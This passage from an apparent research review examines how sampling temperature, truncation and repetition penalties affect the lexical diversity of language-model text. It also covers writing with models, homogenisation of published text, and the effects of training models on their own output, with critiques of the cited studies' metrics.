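| Temperature 1.0 (plain sampling) | 121.4 | 0.0057 | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 0.0022 | 612.5 |
| Top-k 10 | 51.0 | 0.0079 | 5.0 |
| Top-k 100 | 81.7 | 0.0068 | 11.1 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 28.8 | 0.0095 | 2.7 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 83.7 | 0.0067 | 19.1 |
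| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428.2 | 0.0031 | 107.6 |
| Repetition penalty 1.30 | 5,570.6 | 0.0003 | 737.2 |

This model's vocabulary was much less varied than people's at a temperature of 0.7 but more varied at 1.0, so a comparison made at only one temperature can be misleading. The human average lies between the results for 0.9 and 1.0. With truncation, the model scored below the human average at every setting except a top-k of 1,000, which gave an MTLD of 102.5.

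The average MTLD values of 685 and 428 exceed the average text lengths of 384 and 396 tokens. This is possible because MTLD extrapolates. An average of 685 could mean that most texts contained little repetition, or that 1,900 of the 2,000 texts scored a normal 120 while 100 texts of near-nonsense averaged over 11,000. The paper doesn't report medians or spreads, so it isn't clear how a typical text changed.

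Dubois and colleagues define Simpson's index using sampling with replacement, so a text of *N* words can't score below 1/*N*, which is about 0.002 for the longest texts the model could write. The average at the strongest penalty is 0.0003, far below this limit, so they probably used the version without replacement. They also describe the text at a penalty of 1.05 as repetitive because the index had halved, although a lower value means less repetition. They interpret the index correctly elsewhere in the paper.

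Locally typical sampling, a less common method, selects the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the average under the model's next-token distribution, keeping enough of them to reach a set share of the probability. MTLD rose steadily with top-p, but with typical sampling it fell from 74.8 to 52.8 as the share rose from 0.3 to 0.7, then climbed to 87.5 at 0.95. A likely reason is that a small share can exclude the most probable token because its surprisal is too low. Dubois and colleagues nevertheless write that typical sampling behaves like top-p.

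These numbers may not generalize, even among base models. In the newspaper study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, six base models with a repetition penalty of 1.1 still scored below the journalists on MTLD, whereas the same penalty gave Llama 3.2 an average MTLD of 1,600. The news paragraphs had only about 50 words, so the penalty had much less repetition to act on. Dubois and colleagues also sampled from the whole vocabulary, so the penalty shifted some probability from common words to unsuitable ones.

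### Why a nearly certain model barely responds

Tuned models usually have lower next-token entropy than base models, which limits the effect of raising the temperature. At temperature T, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with scores s_i and s_j is exp((s_i − s_j) / T). A model whose score gaps are all twice as wide as another's therefore needs a temperature of 2 to produce the probabilities that the other has at 1. If a token scores 10 points higher than the only other plausible token, its probability is 0.99995 at a temperature of 1 and still 0.993 at 2.

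*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) tested this with word associations. In a large existing dataset, about 100 people had responded to each cue word with the first words that came to mind. The researchers gave 490 of these cues to three tuned models, 100 times each, and counted the different first responses per cue. This count measures across-text diversity, treating each response as a one-word text.

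| | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

People gave an average of 38.4 different responses per cue, more than any model at any temperature. They gave 30 different responses to *beach*, and 47% of people answered *sand*. At a temperature of 1, Qwen answered *sand* all 100 times.

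Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Qwen behaves like one typical person because it is the largest of the three models. They may be right, but the models also differ in developer and training, so comparing only three can't isolate the effect of size. The many-authors objection also applies, because the human figure combines data from about 100 people.

The extra responses at high temperatures were often not ones that people give. The researchers scored each response by how popular it was among people, relative to the average response to the same cue. People's own responses averaged 1.67 on this scale. Mistral's fell from 1.62 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.63 at 2, and Llama's from 2.07 to 1.00, while Qwen's hardly changed. So Mistral came close to people in the number of different responses only by giving many that few or no people had given. Across all 490 cues combined, it gave more different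 responses than people did (9,749 against 9,175).

An earlier collection of word associations generated by models doesn't state the temperature used. Rodriguez and colleagues asked its creators for the setting and got no answer, so they generated their own data. Mistral's count ranged from 3 to 34 depending on the temperature, so a comparison with people means very little if the temperature is unknown.

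### Vocabulary over thousands of reviews

With longer texts, a higher temperature widens the pooled vocabulary of tuned models. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) took 742 books and compared ten reviews of each from the website Goodreads with ten written by a model. They pooled the reviews from each source and counted the distinct words, treating inflected forms of a word as one.

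| | Llama-2-chat, top-p 0.9 | Llama-2-chat, no truncation | GPT-3.5, top-p 0.9 | GPT-3.5, no truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 18,900 | 19,275 | 15,782 | 15,841 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 21,295 | 24,738 | 17,044 | 18,674 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 23,509 | 33,908 | 17,368 | 21,059 |

The human reviews contained 85,334 distinct words, and neither model reached half that number at any setting. The human reviews also had higher word-frequency entropy than any model collection for which Wu and colleagues report it.

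The collections differ in size, however. The human reviews had 300–700 words each, or 2.2–5.2 million in total. The models could write at most 500 tokens per review, or roughly 2.8 million words for 7,420 reviews, and the researchers discarded some of the models' reviews as incoherent. If vocabulary grows with a Heaps exponent of 0.6, the human collection would have to be nearly five times as large as Llama's to account for the smallest gap in the table. Its larger size therefore probably explains only part of the difference. Misspellings and invented names, which are common in online reviews, may explain some more.

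In Llama-2-chat, the effect of removing truncation depended on temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, removing truncation added only 375 words, because the model rarely drew unlikely tokens anyway. At 1.2, it added more than 10,000. Some of these may not be real words, since the discarded reviews contained misspellings such as "excrutiatingly".

The wider vocabulary didn't bring a similar variety of opinions. At a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, Llama-2-chat's reviews were almost all positive for 82% of the books, compared with 3% for human reviews. Asking the model to write as one of ten celebrities lowered that share to 58%. Starting each review at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens was intended to make the reviews more varied by varying their openings, but it produced less diversity of sentiment and topic than a constant 1.2.

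France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. They asked the models to give associations with five American cities and to complete sentences about a trip there, tasks that 173 students had done before. They collected about 173 responses for each combination of model, city, task, prompt and temperature, and counted the distinct words in each set.

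On average, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.8 added about 280 words to this pooled vocabulary. A longer prompt, which asked the model to be creative and to think about the city's attractions, sights and events, added about 370. But the longer prompt also lengthened each response by about 18 words, and longer responses contain more distinct words. Raising the temperature lengthened responses by only about two words, so its effect on vocabulary is easier to interpret. The choice of model had a larger effect than either change. ChatGPT 5.1 used about 400 more distinct words than ChatGPT 3.5, though its responses were also 34 words longer.

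### Single texts by tuned models

Within one text, temperature seems to matter much less for a tuned model than it did for the small base model. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, describe two collections of model-generated text, AI Brown in English and AI Koditex in Czech. For AI Brown, models continued 500 texts from a corpus of British English, using the first 500 words of each as the prompt and keeping the same style. The rest of each original text serves as the human comparison.

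The researchers measured MATTR with a 100-word window at temperatures of 0 and 1. Text was at least as diverse at 1 as at 0 for every model in English and for every model except DeepSeek in Czech. Several Anthropic models from 2024 came close to human writing in diversity at both temperatures. The 500 words of human writing in the prompt may have helped, because a model can pick up style and vocabulary from them. An email or essay that a model writes from a one-line request could easily differ more from human writing.

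*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) found almost no change in type-token ratio between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. Four models answered questions about COVID-19 treatments, with or without extracts from scientific articles in the prompt. Adding the extracts lowered the ratio, but it also lengthened the answers from about 150 tokens to 260–269, which lowers the ratio by itself. The study had no human answers, so it can't show whether the models' answers were more or less lexically diverse than people's.

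Salari and colleagues also report that "token entropy" rose only from 6.34 to 6.37 without the extracts. They describe it as the entropy of the model's output probabilities, but the values are implausibly high for that. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the probability is usually on one token, so next-token entropy should be close to 0. But a 150-token answer with about 100 types would have a word-frequency entropy of around 6.3 bits. The figures were therefore probably calculated from the finished answers, and they don't show that temperature failed to spread the model's probabilities.

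A tuned model's most likely answer is normally fluent and not very repetitive, as are most of the answers it produces at a temperature of 0.9. Sampling a different answer changes which words appear, but not necessarily how many distinct words there are. Base models gain more diversity from a higher temperature because it helps them escape repetitive loops. Milička and colleagues found that the base model davinci-002 tended to repeat the same sentence at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, models tended instead to drift from the topic or style of the prompt.

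Changing the temperature also does little to remove the difference between models and people. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts from five genres, including Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories, with texts by eight tuned models. On average, the models' texts were two standard deviations above the human mean in lexical diversity. The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B write 1,000 texts at each of the temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Of the 14 features they measured, lexical diversity remained the most useful for distinguishing the model from people at all three temperatures. The accuracy of a classifier that used all 14 features fell only from 82.2% to 79.5% as the temperature rose.

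There is less evidence about penalties in tuned models. *Beware of Words*, Martínez and colleagues' 2024 study of early versions of ChatGPT, found that lexical diversity depended on the presence penalty, among other settings.

### Why penalties don't stop a model from repeating its answers

Penalties are based on repetition within one text, and the count resets to zero for the next. Suppose a model always gives three tokens, A, B and C, scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the software always picks the highest score. Without a penalty, the first six tokens are A A A A A A. With a frequency penalty of 1.5, they are A B A C B A. The share of distinct tokens rises from 1/6 to 3/6, but every run still produces the same six tokens.

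When tokens are sampled at random, penalties can make texts differ somewhat more from one another. In the earlier example, the frequency penalty lowers the most likely token's probability from 0.67 to 0.31. This raises next-token entropy from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, so two runs are more likely to choose different tokens at that point. The effect builds up only as the text gets longer, because at the start the model has written nothing to penalise. A penalty that counts only the model's own words therefore can't prevent the repeated email openings that Roongta and colleagues found. Dubois and colleagues generated one text per prompt at each setting, so their experiment doesn't measure how much penalties make answers to the same prompt differ.

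A penalty on repeated tokens also does little against stock phrases that occur only once in each text. In AI Brown, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words, mainly in text by tuned models, and it never occurs in the human corpus. The penalty would lower the chance of a second "testament" in the same text, but it would not affect the first one in each text.

Temperature acts from the first token onwards, so it can make separate answers differ, but only if the model gives the alternatives some probability. Even at a temperature of 2, Qwen gave fewer than three different responses per cue on average.

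### Decoding compared with model and genre

Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, examined how much decoding matters compared with the choice of model and genre. They analysed 467,985 texts from the collection of human and model writing that Zanotto and Aroyehun had used. The models generated their texts with greedy decoding or random sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty where the model allowed one. The researchers measured 67 features of style, mostly grammatical, and plotted the average for each combination.

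Genre had the largest effect. Within a genre, texts by the same model mostly lay close together regardless of the decoding method. The exceptions were GPT-2, MPT and Mistral, whose texts generated with greedy decoding and no penalty resembled each other more than they resembled other texts by the same model. Looping could well explain this, since weaker models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding.

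Type-token ratio is only one of the 67 features, so a model can keep its overall style while its vocabulary scores change a lot. Zanotto and Aroyehun's ratio of 0.92 for a chat model with a repetition penalty comes from the same texts. In Rallapalli and colleagues' analysis, the models' average ratio was close to the human one, yet the ratio was the most useful feature for distinguishing the two groups. The human ratios lay in a narrow range around their mean. An average over all the models and settings combines greedy texts, which tend to have low ratios, with penalised texts, which have high ones, so it could match the human average even if few individual texts did.

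### The cost in coherence

Raising the temperature far enough will eventually push any model's diversity scores above people's, but the text may no longer make sense. Wu and colleagues measured this by discarding reviews with a perplexity above 20. At a temperature of 1, nearly all of Llama-2-chat's reviews passed. At 1.5, the share that passed depended heavily on truncation:

| Top-p at a temperature of 1.5 | Llama-2-chat | Vicuna-13B |
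|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 99% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.98 | 74% | 77% |
| 1.00 (no truncation) | 51% | 68% |

Perplexity is an imperfect test of coherence, because it also penalises original writing. Wu and colleagues did not apply their perplexity limit to the human reviews, some of which might have failed it. But the rejected reviews they quote are clearly incoherent, with sentences that become ungrammatical halfway through.

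France and Albinsson found a similar limit in newer models. At temperatures of about 1.6 and above, some responses began normally and then turned into strange symbols or fragments of several languages. This happened in fewer than 5% of responses from the OpenAI models, and the researchers replaced the obvious failures with new responses. The reasoning versions of Grok failed so often that the researchers used the version without reasoning. Slightly garbled responses may have stayed in the data, where every garbled word counts as a new type.

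The same temperature can also produce different amounts of randomness in different models. OpenAI's temperature scale runs from 0 to 2, but in France and Albinsson's pretests its models gave almost the same response every time at temperatures below 1.0. Mistral's model had a lower practical maximum, so they multiplied its temperatures by 0.75. Instead of setting every model to the same temperature, researchers could test each one over a range of temperatures and report diversity together with the share of coherent texts. This would show how much variety a model can produce before its writing becomes incoherent.

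## People writing with models, published text, and training on model output

People often let a model write only part of a text, and they can edit or reject what it produces. We therefore can't tell how similar their texts will become just from how a model writes by itself. Experiments on people writing with models avoid the many-authors objection, because many people contribute to the texts on both sides of the comparison.

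### Essays with a base model or a tuned model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 native English speakers with writing or copyediting experience. In each session, a writer produced three argumentative essays of about 300 words on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Writers could press Tab to see five continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers collected ten essays per topic in each condition, or 300 in total.

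The researchers ran both models at a temperature of 0.9 with a frequency penalty of 0.5 so that the settings themselves would not reduce variety. The writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and the models supplied roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the essays' main points (ROUGE-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
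| Distinct share of single words | 11.9% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| Distinct share of five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more similar to each other than essays written without a model, a statistically significant difference. Writing with GPT-3 had no significant effect on similarity. The similarity scores in the table come from comparing lists of main points that another model extracted from each essay, but comparing the full essays gave the same result.

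The pooled vocabulary hardly changed, while the share of five-word sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 0.9% to 2.3%. Many of the repeated phrases, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", which occurred 11 times, echoed the question. The GPT-3 essays were slightly longer but still repeated less, so length doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

Nearly all the extra repetition came from text that InstructGPT supplied. In the passages people typed themselves, phrases recurred about as often as in essays written without a model. The writers evidently didn't pick up the model's phrasing within a session, though months of use might have a different effect.

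The effect is small, and the tests probably overstate its statistical significance. They treat the 100 similarity scores in each condition as independent, but each essay also contributes to the scores of the nine others on its topic. All the measures describe sets of essays, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single essay became more or less varied.

### Newer experiments

A larger experiment with a newer model found no such effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write about 500 words on it. They randomly assigned students to work either with access to GPT-4o or without AI, and about 70% of those with access used it. An AI detector flagged 6.6% of the text from the group without access and 22 percentage points more from the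 group with it.

The essays nevertheless had about the same lexical diversity, which the researchers measured by combining the type-token ratio with the share of words used once. The average embedding similarity between essays in the same group rose by only 0.003, from 0.788.

Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essay questions leave room for many valid answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Padmakumar and He's questions were also open-ended and the share of model text was similar. The choice of measure may matter more. Students writing on the same topic received the same introductory reading. Embeddings mainly reflect subject matter, and essays on different topics had a similarity of only 0.16. In Padmakumar and He's study, InstructGPT's clearest effect was on repeated phrases, which Contractor and Reyes did not count. Contractor and Reyes's students also asked the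 model to explain concepts more often than to draft text, so it may have had less influence on their wording.

People's reasons for writing also matter. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two trials, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and one in which 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half worked alone and half used GPT-5-mini. Most of those who used the model asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and the stories often opened with "I woke up". Participants then edited the drafts or made more specific requests, which restored much of the variety, but on most embedding measures the finished texts were still more alike than those written without the model.

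The researchers also offered half of each group a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among people using the model, those offered the originality bonus wrote more varied texts, although the difference was significant only for the pitches. They kept using the model but copied less of its text, and their texts were still less varied than those of people writing without it. An experiment that pays everyone a flat fee may therefore overstate how similar texts become when writers have a reason to stand out.

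### News articles before and after ChatGPT

Studies of published text cover far more writers, but researchers usually can't tell who used a model. In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024. They also split each year's articles in half and compared the halves to estimate how much scores vary by chance.

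| | 2018 | 2024 | Difference between years | Difference between halves of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR | 0.8801 | 0.8812 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas index | 0.0147 | 0.0148 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| MTLD | 214 | 255 | 40 | 5 |
| Words typical of models | 0.230% | 0.347% | 0.117 points | 0.016 points |

MTLD rose sharply, while MATTR and the Maas index barely changed. Fitterer and colleagues suggest that writing assistants replace repeated words with synonyms, which would raise MTLD. Alternatively, MTLD may have become unstable. The researchers removed very common words such as *the*, leaving an average of 286 words per article in 2018 and 326 in 2024. If they scored articles separately, as their description suggests, a typical article would contain only one or two MTLD segments, and a few extreme scores could dominate the average.

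The share of typical model words, such as *delve*, rose by half. The list of these words comes from a study of biomedical abstracts, so it may fit news less well. Comparing two dates also can't show when the rise began, and some of the words may have been spreading before ChatGPT. If models did cause the increase, articles may contain text that a model wrote, or people may have adopted the words after seeing them often. Trott separates these two explanations in *Language models and language change*.

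Fitterer and colleagues set out to test for homogenisation, which they defined as a fall in lexical diversity. But MATTR and MTLD measure variety within texts, not similarity between them. Suppose that half the writers at a newspaper have a MATTR of 0.84 and half have 0.92. If they all adopt the same assistant and then score 0.88, the average stays at 0.88 even though the writers have converged. The researchers themselves doubt that these measures can detect homogenisation in a large collection.

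### Less variation between texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* looks for this kind of convergence by measuring how much scores vary from text to text. For each month from January 2018, the researchers calculated the variance of five measures: type-token ratio, word-frequency entropy, Simpson's index, words used once and a measure of sentence structure. They combined the five variances into one figure. The data are 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts.

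| | Variance before ChatGPT | Sudden change at its release | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | falling | none detected | fell faster |
| Local news | rising slightly | sharp drop | falling |
| Reddit stories | no clear trend | none detected | falling |

Average scores on the measures rose over the same period, so comparing only averages would not have shown the narrowing. But the variance of scores is only an indirect sign of similarity, because two articles with no words in common can have the same type-token ratio. Type-token ratio and entropy also depend on length, so their variance would fall if text lengths became more uniform.

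The timing suggests that models caused the change but doesn't prove it. Abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT. In local news, the drop came almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, which seems too early for thousands of contributors to have changed how they write. A change in the mix of articles could have had the same effect.

The researchers also tested whether the share of text flagged as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for news. This doesn't rule out some other change that affected both series. The Reddit result is particularly fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from just over 60 usable months.

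A separate experiment in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* provides better evidence of cause. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT, with instructions to rephrase them or correct the grammar. Variance fell by about 16–51% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. The exception was Llama 3 correcting the grammar of abstracts, where variance rose by 23%. Models can therefore make a collection more uniform while largely preserving its meaning, but the experiment can't show how much of the decline seen in published text they caused.

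### Scientific papers and revised passages

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) also combined an analysis of published text with an experiment. They compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They then had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the earlier papers, using prompts that their colleagues and students reported using.

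The experiment helped separate changes in style from changes in subject. Later papers used *prompt* more often and *embedding* less often, which reflects new research topics. They also used *utilize* and *subsequently* more, and *use* and *then* less. Almost all the words whose frequency changed in both the papers and GPT-3.5's revisions were general words like these, so model use is a likely cause. But very common words such as *the* don't fit this explanation. They were associated with later papers but became less frequent when GPT-3.5 revised a passage.

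Longer words and higher word-frequency entropy were associated with both the later papers and the revised passages. The researchers also report lower lexical diversity by Simpson's index, though they say the pattern was not entirely consistent. These associations come from a regression with 24 text features, which estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant, so they don't show that average entropy rose or that average diversity by Simpson's index fell.

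Miletić and Falk found higher values of "Simpson's D" in human text and took them to mean greater diversity. If their software used the version that falls as diversity rises, the later papers and revised passages were more diverse by Simpson's index, in agreement with the entropy result. The two measures can also disagree when both are read correctly, because Simpson's index gives more weight to common words.

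### Training on model output

If published text becomes more uniform, models trained on it may too. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, tested an extreme case before they built their benchmark of base and tuned models. They trained a small base model, OPT-350M, on human writing and had it generate new texts. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on those texts alone, and continued the process for six rounds. The table shows distinct words and distinct three-word sequences as shares of the total, after the researchers cut the texts to a fixed length.

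| | Human text | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, words | 7.36% | 5.99% | 3.66% |
| Scientific abstracts, words | 3.09% | 2.06% | 1.69% |
| Stories, words | 2.23% | 0.84% | 0.61% |
| News summaries, three-word sequences | 81.1% | 68.5% | 49.2% |
| Scientific abstracts, three-word sequences | 75.0% | 48.3% | 29.5% |
| Stories, three-word sequences | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |

Both shares fell in every round for all three tasks. But the first model was trained only on human text, so the drop between the first two columns isn't an effect of training on model output. Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declined fastest in stories, the most creative task. For distinct words, this is true only if that first drop is included, because from round 1 to round 6 the share fell by 27% in stories and 39% in news summaries.

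Filtering out the 20% of stories that another model rated least acceptable as English made the decline steeper, probably because the filter favoured conventional sentences. Adding some unused human stories in each round slowed the decline only slightly.

The sampling settings probably contributed to these losses. Temperatures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and top-p from 0.1 to 0.9, which artificially narrowed the text used to train each later model.

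### Rényi entropies

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, varied the sampling settings and found that different measures of diversity could move in opposite directions. The paper compares these measures using Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of running words that belong to each type, the Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = log₂(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

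The order determines how much weight common words receive:

- At order 0, every type counts equally, so the entropy is log₂ of the number of types.
- At order 1, which the formula approaches as a limit, it is the ordinary Shannon entropy.
- At order 2, it is −log₂ Σ p², which is Simpson's index on a logarithmic scale with the direction reversed. This is called collision entropy.
- At infinite order, only the most common word matters, and the entropy is −log₂ of its share. This is called min-entropy.

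In an invented example, two texts each have 100 running words. In the first, one word occurs 20 times and 80 others occur once each. In the second, 50 words occur twice each.

| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word 20 times, 80 words once | 6.34 | 5.78 | 4.38 | 2.32 |
| 50 words twice | 5.64 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 5.64 |

The text in the top row is more diverse by number of types and by Shannon entropy, but less diverse by the two higher orders. Moving from one text to the other therefore raises some measures and lowers others, even when all are calculated correctly.

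Srivastava found this pattern when GPT-2 was trained on its own output over nine rounds. The training text was sampled at different temperatures without truncation, but the final texts were all sampled with the same settings. The table shows the change from the original model in bits, for texts of equal length. The last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which was not used in this training.

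| Training temperature | Distinct words | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order | Perplexity on the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −87% | −2.91 | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8 times higher |
| 1.0 | −43% | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8 times higher |
| 1.1 | +85% | +0.88 | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1 times higher |

At a temperature of 1.0, the model lost many of its rarer words, but it also relied less on the most common ones. The share of *the* fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. A count of distinct words would therefore show a loss of diversity, while Simpson's index would show a gain. Perplexity shows that the model became worse at predicting human prose in all three cases, including those where diversity appeared to rise.

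Text length could also reverse the result. At the same temperature, the average type-token ratio in 100-word passages rose from 0.746 to 0.841, even though the vocabulary of the whole collection shrank by 43%. Short passages scored higher because they repeated common words less often, and the loss of rare words appeared only in longer samples. In texts of up to 1,000 words, the final model used more distinct words than the original.

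### How a repetition penalty reversed the result

Srivastava also compared a top-p of 0.8 with no truncation in ten combinations of model, language and training method, always at a temperature of 1. With truncation, the number of distinct words (characters for Chinese) fell in all ten, by 59–92%. Without truncation, it fell in eight and rose in two.

Collision entropy fell in nine of the ten truncated cases, in line with the decline that Guo and colleagues found under restrictive settings. It rose only for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning alone didn't explain the exception, because collision entropy fell for SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, another small tuned model.

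The cause was a default setting. Qwen's configuration file includes a repetition penalty of 1.1, and the software applied it automatically whenever the model generated text. When Srivastava turned it off and repeated the training, the exception disappeared:

| Qwen with a top-p of 0.8 | Distinct words | Order 0 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | −59% | −1.30 | +0.47 | +1.62 |
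| No penalty | −86% | −2.84 | −1.18 | −0.19 |

After nine rounds, the model has a smaller vocabulary but uses it more evenly, probably because truncation and the penalty affect different words. Truncation leaves each new model with fewer rare words to learn from, while the penalty mostly affects words such as *the* and *of*, which have nearly always occurred already. The next model learns from text in which those words are less frequent, and the penalty reduces them again.

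The penalty also explains one of the two cases in which the number of distinct words rose without truncation. That case was again Qwen, where the number rose by 36% with the penalty and fell by 26% without it. The other case was a version of GPT-2 trained by updating only a small set of added weights. It had no penalty, and the number rose by 46%.

These models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most learned only from their own output. Developers who mix in human text may see less damage. In one of Srivastava's tests, which used a top-p of 0.95, adding 10% human text to each round limited the rise in perplexity to 1.6 times. Guo and colleagues found that fresh human stories hardly slowed the loss of diversity, but the two results are compatible because perplexity and diversity are different measures.

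A smaller, more evenly used vocabulary isn't always a sign of damage. When Srivastava trained models on human text rather than model output, the number of distinct words fell by about 36% and the most common word became less dominant, but the models got better at predicting human prose. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting entropies of several orders for a stated text length, along with a separate measure of quality.
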